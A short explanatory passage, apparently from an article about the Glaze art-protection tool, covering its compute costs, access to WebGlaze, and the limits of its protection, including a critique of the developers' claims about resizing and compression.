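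Glaze is free, but it takes computing time. At the speeds reported in the original paper, a portfolio of 100 works would take two hours on a graphics card or about 12 hours on an ordinary processor, though version 2.0 should be faster. The Glaze Project directs people with Macs, older computers or unsuitable graphics cards to WebGlaze, which runs on rented servers and also works from a phone. Research grants pay for WebGlaze. Artists need a free invitation to use it, which the project offers only to those who don't use generative AI.

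Glaze's developers warn on their website that it is less effective, or not effective at all, for styles that generators already reproduce well, such as Impressionism or popular kinds of anime. They also tell artists that resizing, compression and added noise don't break Glaze, which is too reassuring because shrinking and compression weakened even version 2.1 in the test by Nasyrov and colleagues. The site's list of known attacks includes noisy upscaling and IMPRESS but not LightShed, whose developers announced it in June 2025.
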